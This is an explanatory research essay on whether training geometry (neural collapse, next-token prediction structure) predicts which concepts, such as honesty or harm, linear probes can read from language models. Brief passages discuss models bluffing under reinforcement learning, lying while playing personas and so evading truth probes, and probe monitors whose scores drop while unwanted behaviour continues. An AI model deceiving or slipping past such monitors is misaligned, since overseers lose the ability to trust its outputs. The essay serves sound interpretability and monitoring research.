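# Does training geometry predict which alignment-relevant concepts become linearly readable?

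## What it means to read a concept with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network. They use it to test whether that activity can reveal some property of the input, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement. Linear probes matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. If a probe could detect from internal activity that a model was about to lie, a developer could catch the lie without trusting what the model writes. Whether this works depends on how training arranges the network's internal activity. Several mathematical theories describe what arrangement to expect, but it is much less clear whether they also predict which concepts a probe will find, such as honesty, harm or intent.

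### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the activation at one position can draw on all earlier positions but no later ones, and that the model generates its answer from the last position after the final layer. Anyone who fits a probe therefore has to choose a layer and a position, and the information available to the probe depends on that choice.

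The probe itself is one line of arithmetic. It gives an activation h the score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights and b shifts the threshold. A positive score means "concept present", a negative one "absent". To find w and b, one takes labelled examples, with y = +1 or −1, and minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)), which is large when scores have the wrong sign. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception, uses this loss, and leaves the language model's own weights alone while fitting the probe.

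Researchers use simple linear probes because a more powerful classifier might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the network, a worry that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace through the earlier probing literature in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. However, a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing. The network may encode it in a non-linear form, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong concept. The survey gives the example of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, where probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy but probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

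An even simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. This difference-of-means vector v describes how activations move when the concept changes, while a probe's weights w describe how to combine coordinates into a score. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that these are different mathematical objects, although both are stored as a list of d numbers. Under a change of coordinates h → Ah, v becomes Av and w becomes A^(−T)w. A cosine between them is therefore meaningful only after choosing how to measure angles.

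Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two classes almost perfectly but scores the negatives higher. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a truth probe moved to a new setting scored 0.000 in some middle layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. AUROC does not depend on the threshold b.

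### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The strong form, that all concepts are directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is almost impossible to refute. They propose asking instead whether the hypothesis holds for one model, one layer, one concept and one set of test data at a time, which seems right.

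The best-known exact definition comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. For them a concept is anything that can vary on its own, as the sex of a monarch can ("king", "queen") while the language stays the same. The model turns a context x into a vector λ(x), stores a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The concept has a linear representation among the words if there is one vector v such that, for every pair of words that differ only in the concept,

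γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = a·v, with a > 0.

The number a may differ from pair to pair, but it must be positive so that "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point in the same direction rather than opposite ones. A similar definition covers pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x)·γ(queen) − λ(x)·γ(king), which by the definition equals a·λ(x)·v. So the same v works as probe weights for every pair. Park and colleagues also prove that adding the context version of the direction to λ(x) makes the concept more likely without affecting the other concepts that can vary independently of it.

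They then tested 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did; the exception was the relation of a thing to its part. When they added the male-to-female direction to the context "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

These results do not yet support much of a conclusion about honesty or harm. The 27 concepts are matters of grammar, vocabulary and translation, and the proofs cover only the final layer, whereas Lee and colleagues find that researchers mostly report the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Training alone also does not determine which angles between concepts are the right ones. Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every prediction of the model unchanged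 but can change those angles. Park and colleagues respond by choosing a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

### Separable, transferable, used

"The model represents honesty linearly" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

A concept is separable if a linear probe tells the two classes apart on held-out examples of the kind it was fitted on. It is transferable if a probe fitted in one context still tells them apart in another, such as a new topic, a new language or a different persona. The model uses the concept if its output depends on the direction the probe found.

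Linear separability does not guarantee that a probe will transfer to new contexts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that classes can be linearly separable without any consistent direction for the concept. Suppose that honest and dishonest answers differ along one axis in trivia questions and along a perpendicular axis in sales talk. A probe fitted within either context does well, and a probe fitted on both together can also do well by pointing halfway between the axes. But the trivia probe performs at chance on sales talk. Transfer matters most for a monitor that must work in situations nobody collected examples of, so "linearly readable" as an alignment claim should mean both separable and transferable.

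Neither shows that the model uses the concept. Laubrock asked six open-weight language models and their further-trained versions whether statements were true, including negated ones. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several of the less-trained models gave answers that did not reflect it. To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene on the model. Adding a direction tests whether the output responds to it, and removing the direction tests whether ordinary behaviour depends on it. The direction for refusal, a model's declining to answer, has passed both tests in work that Yao and colleagues discuss, although they object that "the direction" is a different kind of object in each test.

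### How much alignment a probe needs to transfer

Transfer has a convenient measure. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, take a concept (square or circle) in two contexts (red or blue). In each context they subtract the average activation for circles from the average for squares, which gives two vectors, u_red and u_blue. The parallelism score is the cosine between them:

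α = u_red·u_blue / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

They call it "abstraction", a term from neuroscience. At α = 1 the concept has the same direction in both contexts, which they show is the same condition as in Park and colleagues' definition, including the sign. At α = −1 the concept lies on the same line in both contexts but points the opposite way in one of them.

The score translates into an error rate. Take the red difference of means, scaled to length one, as the probe, and apply it to blue examples after centring them on the midpoint between the two blue averages. Write u for the blue concept direction. The blue squares now average +u/2 and the blue circles −u/2. Along the probe those averages shrink to +‖u‖α/2 and −‖u‖α/2, because only the part of u that points the same way as the probe counts. If the scores spread around each average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the share that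 falls on the wrong side of zero is

error ≈ Φ(−(‖u‖/2σ)·α)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that ‖u‖/2σ = 2, so that each class sits two standard deviations from the threshold when the directions match. The same assumptions also give the AUROC.

| α | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 50% (chance) | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.08 |

The transfer error depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread, as well as on α. If that separation doubled, α = 0.5 would again give an error of about 2%, so transfer can be excellent even with a middling cosine. The centring step requires knowing the midpoint in the new context, which usually takes labelled examples from that context. Without centring, a shift of all activations along the probe can push every example to one side of the threshold. Accuracy on a balanced test then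 drops to chance, while AUROC is unchanged. The formula is derived under stated assumptions, and Yang and colleagues found that it matched the transfer errors of a small network trained on synthetic data. It does not predict what α will be for honesty in a real language model.

### The stages of training, and two ways to follow a probe through them

Language models go through several kinds of training. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) organises the theory of language models by stage of development and treats "training" and "alignment" as separate stages. In pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to assign high probability to the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation trains it towards responses that people or other models prefer and away from those they reject; direct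 preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks that a program can grade. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A model can prove that code is buggy by giving an input on which the code fails, but no test can prove that code is correct. Rewarding the model for answering "correct" without proof may therefore teach it to bluff.

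Training supplies next tokens, example answers, comparisons and scores. It does not have to include a label such as "honest" or "intends harm" at any stage, so any direction for honesty has to arise as a by-product. This makes it hard to apply theories about training labels to alignment concepts.

To see how a later stage of training affects a concept, researchers save checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) and probe them. They can fit a probe before the later stage and apply it unchanged to the new checkpoint (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on the new checkpoint's activations (a refitted probe). *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses frozen probes for true and false statements, fitting them on the unmodified model and scoring them on each fine-tuned version.

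If the frozen probe still works, the concept is still readable along the old direction. Bottman and Oblomkov found this in a model that had learned to bluff on a logic task, where a probe fitted before the reinforcement learning still read the truth. If the frozen probe fails but a refitted one succeeds, the concept is still separable but its direction has changed, and one can treat the two checkpoints as the two contexts in the formula above. If both fail, the concept is no longer linearly separable at that layer. A drop in the frozen probe's score is therefore weak evidence about behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the score can fall because the activations drift, even while the unwanted behaviour continues.

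Refitted probes have the opposite weakness, because they use whatever currently separates the classes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that AUROC for distinguishing honest from dishonest conditions rose by 0.16 to 0.28 in five models after fine-tuning on incorrect responses. The study cautions that this rise does not prove that a representation of honesty grew stronger. The probe may be detecting a signature left by the fine-tuning itself.

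### Which concepts, and four views of them

Much confusion comes from treating related concepts, such as truth and honesty, as one. A speaker is honest when they say what they believe, so an honest speaker can say something false. This difference shows up in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), where a standard truth probe performed close to chance on lies that models told while playing a persona.

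The harmfulness of a request is likewise distinct from refusal, which is the model's behavior. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. A user's intent is a fact about the person, and the text is only evidence of it, since a nurse and a poisoner can ask about the same lethal dose in the same words. The model's own intent is the hardest case because there is no agreed way to label it. Researchers usually have to set up a situation, such as instructing the model to sabotage a task, and assume that the model has the corresponding intent.

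Four views differ on which concepts a probe should be able to read. The first, neural collapse, is that training labels determine the geometry. Activations of each class shrink to a single point, the points end up equally far apart, and a concept is readable to the extent that it lines up with the labels. The second view is that a concept becomes linear when it helps to predict later text. It builds on work such as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), which derives linear structure from the next-token objective and how gradient descent optimises it. The third, which Yang and colleagues work out mathematically, is that the structure of the inputs, the depth of the network and the length of training determine how parallel a concept's directions become. The fourth, a sceptical view, is that good probe scores often reflect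 the data used to fit and test the probe more than any concept inside the model.

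## Neural collapse: the view that training labels fix the geometry

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in the last layer of a neural network classifier late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found it in image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training long after the networks had classified almost every training picture correctly, and the last-layer activations moved towards the same symmetrical arrangement on every dataset. That arrangement depends on the number of labels, not on what is in the pictures. If neural networks in general behaved this way, we could predict from the labels alone which concepts a linear probe will read.

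### The four properties

We assume each class has n training examples. The last-layer activation of example i in class k is h_{k,i}. The average activation is μ_k for class k and μ over all classes, and the centred class mean is m_k = μ_k − μ. The network's final step is linear and gives an activation h the score w_k·h + b_k for class k.

As training continues, the variation within each class becomes negligible compared with the distances between classes:

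(1/Kn) Σ ‖h_{k,i} − μ_k‖² → 0.

The centred class means become equally long, with equal angles between them:

‖m_j‖ = ‖m_k‖ and cos(m_j, m_k) = −1/(K−1) for all j ≠ k.

The classifier's weights come to point along the class means, w_k = c·m_k, with the same positive c for every class. And the network's decision reduces to picking the nearest class mean:

argmax_k (w_k·h + b_k) = argmin_k ‖h − μ_k‖.

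The class means form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex frame. Two classes sit opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The centred means of K classes sum to zero. If they all have length r and every pair has the same cosine, squaring the sum gives 0 = Kr² + K(K−1)r²·cos, so the cosine must be −1/(K−1).

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that the average pairwise cosine of K equally long centred vectors is −1/(K−1) in any arrangement, so an average near that value is no evidence of a simplex frame. Evidence for one requires measuring how much the cosines of individual pairs deviate from the average. Papyan and colleagues measured this, so their evidence remains valid.

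They trained 480 networks on seven image datasets with three architectures, and for each of the 21 combinations they examined the network with the best test accuracy. They also proved that, for an optimal linear classifier, the alignment of the weights and the nearest-mean rule follow from the other two properties. The last step is easy to check. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2m_k·(h − μ) + ‖m_k‖².

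Only the middle term differs between classes, so the nearest class mean is the one with the largest m_k·(h − μ). This quantity is the classifier's score once the weights line up with the means.

### Why labels alone can determine the optimum

The standard explanation uses a drastic simplification. In the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced, the activation of each training example is a free variable that the optimiser can put anywhere. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any activations it needs. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study a version close to ordinary training, which minimises

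average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative log of the probability given to the correct label. W, H and b contain the weights, activations and thresholds, and the λ terms penalise large values (regularisation). The formula does not include the inputs.

We can see why the optimum is a simplex frame by leaving out b. With the weights fixed, the activation for every example of class k solves the same minimization problem. The penalty makes this problem strictly convex, so it has a single solution, and all examples of class k share one activation, h_k.

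The cross-entropy loss for class k is log(1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^(−(w_k−w_j)·h_k)). It depends only on the margins (w_k − w_j)·h_k by which the correct label's logit exceeds each wrong label's logit. Because the loss is convex in these margins, it is lowest for a given average margin when all the margins are equal.

The remaining step is to make the average margin large without making the vectors long. Summed over all pairs of classes, the margins come to K·Σ_k (w_k − w̄)·h_k, where w̄ is the average weight vector. A dot product of vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way, so h_k must be proportional to w_k − w̄. Shifting all the weights together does not affect the margins, so the penalty sets w̄ to zero. Equal margins now require w_j·w_k to be the same for every pair of classes. Since the weights sum to zero, they must also have equal length, so they form a simplex frame.

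Zhu and colleagues prove that simplex frames are the only global optima when the classes are the same size and the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. If there are more dimensions than classes, there are no other local minima either, so gradient descent from a random start should reach the frame. In real networks, three quite different optimisers all led to collapse.

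Their most telling experiment replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Wide enough networks still collapsed, even though pictures with the same label had nothing else in common. This is strong evidence that labels can override inputs.

### Conditions, and what happens to rare labels

The result requires each training example to have exactly one correct label (a "one-hot" label), the classes to be of equal size, and training to continue until the loss is close to zero. The frame's K equally spaced, centred points span K−1 dimensions, so the number of classes, K, must also be at most one more than the dimension of the representation space. Next-token prediction usually breaks several of these conditions.

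Unequal class sizes change the geometry greatly. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) gave some classes R times as many examples as the others. As R grows, the common classes dominate the loss and the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together. Above a finite threshold these vectors coincide, so the network gives all the rare classes the same probability, an effect the paper calls minority collapse. Fang, He and colleagues found the threshold by solving the simplified model numerically, since their proof covers only the limit of infinite R. They then saw the effect in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on clothing images. In the unconstrained features model, examples from two labels with identical weights have the same optimization problem, so their activations must also coincide and a probe could not tell the labels apart.

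Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe a milder outcome, which applies as the penalties shrink towards zero. Whatever the class sizes, the scores w_c·h_i take only two values, up to a common scale: 1 − 1/K when c is the correct label of example i and −1/K when it is not. Put these numbers in a matrix Z with one row per class and one column per example, and take its singular value decomposition Z = VΛUᵀ. The lengths and angles of the weights and activations then follow from

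WᵀW = VΛVᵀ and HᵀH = UΛUᵀ.

Here the columns of W are the weight vectors and the columns of H are the activations. The arrangement is called SELI (simplex-encoded-labels interpolation) and equals the simplex frame when classes are balanced. When they are imbalanced, activations still collapse to their class means, but the means are no longer equally spaced. With ten classes, half of them a hundred times rarer than the rest, the formulas give a cosine of 0.34 between the weight vectors of two rare classes, compared with −0.11 in the balanced case. In experiments with imbalanced image datasets, networks approached SELI much faster than they approached the simplex frame, but convergence worsened as the imbalance grew.

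### From the simplified model to deep networks

One objection to treating activations as free variables is that real activations have to be computed from real inputs. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) largely answer it in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. ResNets are image networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input, and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, share this additive design. For both, they prove that the best possible solution approaches that of the unconstrained features model as the number of layers L grows, with the remaining distance shrinking roughly as 1/√L.

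A one-dimensional example shows the main idea. Suppose a network must multiply its input by e^a, and each of its L layers multiplies by 1 + x. Then x is about a/L, and the total penalty on the weights is L·(a/L)² = a²/L, which approaches zero as L grows. A deep network can therefore move activations anywhere with almost no penalty. Only the penalty on the last layer still matters, as in the simplified model.

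The theorem describes the best solution, but gradient descent may not find it. The proof's construction also uses a separate group of layers to move each training example, while a large language model has far more training examples than layers. For standard transformer blocks, which contain two linear layers in a row, the proof also requires the penalty to weaken with depth. Because of these limits, the experiments matter as much as the theorem. Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on two image datasets and a set of film reviews, and collapse became more pronounced with depth.

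The proof has two limits that directly affect probes. It covers any fixed number of final layers but not a fixed fraction of the network, so it does not apply to the middle layers, where linear structure tends to be clearest. It also requires that identical texts always have identical labels. Súkeník and colleagues note that this is realistic for classifying harmful content but not for pretraining a language model, where the same context can continue in many ways.

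### What collapse implies for a concept

The claims below about which concepts a probe can read from a fully collapsed network follow from the geometry, except where an experimental result is named.

Any grouping of the labels is separable. Let y_k = +1 for labels inside the group and −1 for those outside, and use the weights w = Σ_k y_k m_k. On class j the score is

w·m_j = r²·K/(K−1)·(y_j − ȳ),

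where r is the length of each m_k and ȳ is the average of the y values. Adding r²·K/(K−1)·ȳ makes the score positive for exactly the labels in the group. This works because the corners of a simplex are affinely independent, meaning that one can choose a linear score's value at each corner freely.

Ten labels can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and in a collapsed network a linear probe can separate the groups perfectly in every case. The margin depends on how many labels fall on each side, not on what they mean, so "airplane, cat or ship" is as readable as any other group of three. A high probe score is therefore no evidence that the network treats the group as a concept.

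Transfer is another matter. Let the four labels be red square (1), red circle (2), blue square (3) and blue circle (4). The two shape directions are then μ₁ − μ₂ (red) and μ₃ − μ₄ (blue). Any two different centred means have the same dot product, −r²/3, so

(μ₁ − μ₂)·(μ₃ − μ₄) = m₁·m₃ − m₁·m₄ − m₂·m₃ + m₂·m₄ = 0.

The parallelism score α is zero because opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular. A shape probe fitted on red examples gives blue squares and blue circles the same score, exactly at its threshold, even though a probe fitted on both colours separates all the squares from all the circles. The same happens with larger groups, as long as the two contexts share no labels. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on eight colour-and-shape labels. The larger ones ended up close to this arrangement, after an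 earlier phase in which examples with a shared attribute sat closer together.

The answer depends on how the labels encode the concept. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, instead of one for each combination, α should be 1. Yang and colleagues, whose formula links α to transfer error, derive this for linear networks. In their solution, the structure of the inputs also affects the result when the labels encode combinations.

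The predictions for a fully collapsed network with balanced one-hot labels are then as follows.

| Relation of the concept to the training labels | Separable | Transferable |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is the label, in every context | Yes | Yes (α = 1) |
| The concept groups several labels, with different labels in each context | Yes | No (α = 0) |
| The concept varies among examples with the same label | No | No |

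In a filter trained on two labels, harmful and harmless, harmfulness should be readable along one direction whatever the topic, because the topic is not part of the label. The difference between a malicious request and a careless one should disappear if both are labeled harmful.

Imbalance can make transfer worse than chance. Suppose that squares are R times as common as circles in both colours. The SELI formulas then give

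α = (q − p)/(q + p), with q = √(2/(R+1)) and p = (1 + 1/√R)/2.

This is 0 for R = 1, −0.21 for R = 10 and −0.59 for R = 100. A probe fitted on red examples would tend to swap the labels of blue ones, even after centring. Dishonest or harmful behaviour is usually the rare value of its concept, so the imbalanced case may matter more than the balanced one.

However, the prediction that transfer fails at α = 0 is fragile, because a large class separation ‖u‖/2σ can make up for a small α, and collapse makes that separation very large. If ‖u‖/2σ is 20, an α of only 0.1 brings the error down to about 2%. Collapse drives both α and σ towards zero, and the theorems do not determine which effect is larger in a network that has only nearly collapsed.

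Probes also have to work on new inputs, but the unconstrained features model defines activations only for the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that collapse on training data did not carry over to test data, and that in several settings stronger collapse went with worse test performance, including on transfer to new tasks. However, Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy rise slightly during the final phase of training in most of their networks, and other researchers have found collapse on test examples and even on new classes.

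### What survives inside a label

The prediction that differences within a label disappear has been tested most directly. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet on only the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the activations collapsed into five clusters in a simplex frame. They then used an unsupervised algorithm to look for two subclusters within each cluster, and fitted a linear probe to the ten resulting groups. The probe recovered the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The subclusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

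Both findings can be true because collapse measures compare the variation within a class to the distance between classes. Suppose that airplanes and dogs share a class and differ by a thousandth of the distance between merged classes, while the random scatter is ten times smaller than that difference. The variation within the class is then negligible by any collapse measure, but the two kinds of picture are ten scatter-widths apart, so a probe can separate them by using larger weights. The difference disappears only in the limit of exact collapse, which no training run reaches.

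A defender of the labels view can point out that the result is not universal. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu saw the finer structure in two architectures but not in a third, VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings. The structure also depended on what the merged classes had in common. When they trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, crabs and lobsters mixed together, as did bicycles and motorcycles, while buses and trains stayed apart from the bicycles.

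The labels therefore determine which differences are large, and the inputs influence which small differences survive. For the harmful-content filter, the prediction that malicious and careless requests become indistinguishable is too strong as it stands. It would be more plausible if the two kinds of request were as similar to the network as crabs and lobsters are, but the labels don't determine whether they are.

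## What next-token prediction does to the geometry

A language model in pretraining is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the correct label for each context (the text so far) is the token that comes next. The last layer has the same form as in an image classifier. The score, or logit, of token z after context j is w_z·h_j, where w_z is the token's weight vector and h_j is the activation at the end of the context. But neural collapse does not apply directly. If it did, the activations for all contexts that precede "dog" would shrink to one point, which would be as far from the point for "cat" as from the point for "although".

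### Why the conditions for collapse fail

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the conditions for neural collapse that language modelling breaks. A simplex frame in d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 classes, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than the number of dimensions in their activations. Token frequencies are also very unequal. Even in TinyStories, a dataset of simple machine-written children's stories, the average token occurs about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Developers also usually stop training after a few passes through the data, long before the loss stops falling.

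Many contexts also have no single correct label. More than half of the TinyStories sequences start with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The best possible model gives the comma a probability of about 0.75, so its loss cannot reach zero.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on TinyStories, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, to see how close they came to collapse anyway. In larger and longer-trained models, activations with the same next token varied less relative to the distances between classes, and the models' predictions agreed more often with the nearest class mean. Both trends correlated with lower loss on stories outside the training set. The class means also spread more evenly over a sphere, a looser version of the simplex frame that is possible even with more classes than dimensions. But the angles between the means became less equal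 as the models grew, and the weights did not become aligned with the means.

Model size could explain both the collapse and the lower loss, so Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of their training data.

| Property | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Small spread within classes | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Class means equally long | 0.03 | 0.49 |
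| Angles between means equal | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Means spread evenly over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Weights point along means | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Weights and means equally aligned for every token | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Decision agrees with nearest mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Some link with performance therefore remains at a fixed model size, at least for a tiny model after one pass through the data. The trend with size is less certain, because Wu and Papyan's measure of spread depends on the scale of the activations. It divides the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between means, rather than by the square. Abrahao used a similar measure in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and found a 145-fold improvement across the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes. Of that, a factor of 64 came from the largest model having eight times as many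 dimensions as the smallest. With the usual squared distance, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

### When several tokens can come next

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, adapt the unconstrained features model to contexts with several possible continuations. Let p_j(z) be the share of occurrences of context j that continue with token z, and π_j the frequency of the context. Training then minimises

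−Σ_j π_j Σ_z p_j(z) log softmax_z(Wh_j) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²),

where softmax_z is the probability that the model gives to z. The numbers p_j(z) act as a "soft label", which replaces the single correct answer.

As the penalty λ shrinks towards zero, the model's probabilities approach p_j. For two tokens z and z′ that both occur after context j, this fixes the difference between their logits:

(w_z − w_z′)·h_j = log(p_j(z)/p_j(z′)).

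A token v that never follows context j needs a probability of zero, so its logit gap (w_z − w_v)·h_j from any token z that does follow j has to grow without limit. These gaps eventually dominate the geometry. If we divide all logits by the size of the gaps, the finite log-ratios between tokens that do occur shrink to zero. This leaves a matrix L with a row for each token and a column for each context. In each column, all possible next tokens have the same logit, and every other token's logit is at least 1 lower.

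Many matrices satisfy these constraints, and the penalty selects among them. For a given product WH = L, the smallest possible value of ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) is the sum of L's singular values, so the solution is the L for which this sum is smallest. Its singular value decomposition L = UΣVᵀ then gives the weights and activations, up to a rotation and an overall scale:

W = UΣ^(1/2) and H = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ.

L depends on which tokens can follow each context, not on how often they do. Two contexts with the same possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the odds are 90 to 10 in one and 10 to 90 in the other. The odds are encoded as a finite difference between the two activations, which a probe could read although it is small relative to the length of the vectors.

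Finding L usually takes numerical optimisation, but a simpler matrix is a good substitute. It has a 1 where a token can follow a context and a 0 where it cannot, with each column's average then subtracted. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues prove that this centred matrix is the solution in a perfectly symmetrical case, and they give a test for finding other cases where it is. They also trained a four-layer transformer on a tiny dataset, with 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, until the loss was almost at its minimum. The cosines between its activations closely resembled those they had computed from the data alone.

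### A small matrix by hand

Take four tokens and six contexts. "The vet treated the" can continue with "dog" or "cat", and "The gardener watered the" with "rose" or "tulip". The other four contexts mention barking, purring, thorns and a bulb, and each allows only one token. The centred matrix is

| | vet | gardener | barking | purring | thorns | bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | ½ | −½ | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
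| cat | ½ | −½ | −¼ | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ |
| rose | −½ | ½ | −¼ | −¼ | ¾ | −¼ |
| tulip | −½ | ½ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¾ |

The singular directions for tokens are the eigenvectors of the matrix of dot products between rows. The row for "dog" has a dot product of 1.25 with itself, 0.25 with "cat" and −0.75 with each plant. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, −1, −1) therefore gives 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3 in the first position and, by symmetry, 3, −3 and −3 in the others. So (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, and its singular value is √3 ≈ 1.73. The directions (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) have singular value 1.

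The leading direction separates animals from plants, and the weaker ones separate "dog" from "cat" and "rose" from "tulip". No label mentions animals. The category appears because both animals can follow the vet and both plants can follow the gardener. This matrix passes the test of Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, so here the shortcut is exact and we can compute the activations:

| Context | Animal–plant | Dog–cat | Rose–tulip |
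|---|---|---|---|
| vet | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| gardener | −0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| barking | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0 |
| purring | 0.38 | −0.71 | 0 |
| thorns | −0.38 | 0 | 0.71 |
| bulb | −0.38 | 0 | −0.71 |

A probe that uses only the first coordinate correctly classifies all six contexts by whether an animal comes next. Whether a probe learns this distinction depends on its training examples. The difference between vet and gardener lies entirely along the first coordinate, and its parallelism score α with the difference between barking and thorns is about 0.6. But α between the barking–thorns and purring–bulb differences is −0.27, so a probe fit on barking against thorns swaps the two classes when applied to purring against bulb. Most of what it learned was "dog" against "rose". A probe can therefore miss a category that is a leading direction of the geometry when the training examples involve too few of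 the category's tokens.

### Categories in larger vocabularies

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) applies the same decomposition to larger datasets and studies when each direction appears during training. With a squared loss instead of cross-entropy, a direction with singular value σ appears after a time proportional to 1/σ. In the example above, the model would take 58% as long to learn to tell animals from plants as to learn to tell "dog" from "cat". A two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy on sentences about animals and plants showed the same order. It learned the two broad categories by epoch 20 and finer ones, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

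In ordinary text, however, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that individual singular directions were generally hard to interpret. They used subsets of TinyStories and of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts. When they grouped tokens by their signs on the leading five to seven directions together, they found recognisable categories that were mostly grammatical, including past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. A meaningful category therefore need not have a singular direction of its own.

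There are two larger problems. The proofs assume at least as many dimensions as tokens, but models usually have fewer. The proofs also depend on contexts sharing possible next tokens, but a long context almost never occurs twice. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao et al.) points out that most training on long texts is therefore effectively one-hot, with a single observed next token per context. The soft-label account then doesn't explain why the barking and purring contexts would be similar.

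Shorter-range statistics may fill part of this gap. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from how often pairs of words occur near each other, which does not require whole contexts to repeat. The study found the predicted geometry in both word embeddings and transformers, and the geometry persisted when the researchers substantially perturbed the statistics. This supports the idea that co-occurrence shapes activations. For long contexts, though, the network also has to treat similar inputs alike, which the unconstrained features model leaves out because it ignores inputs.

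### Where the variance goes

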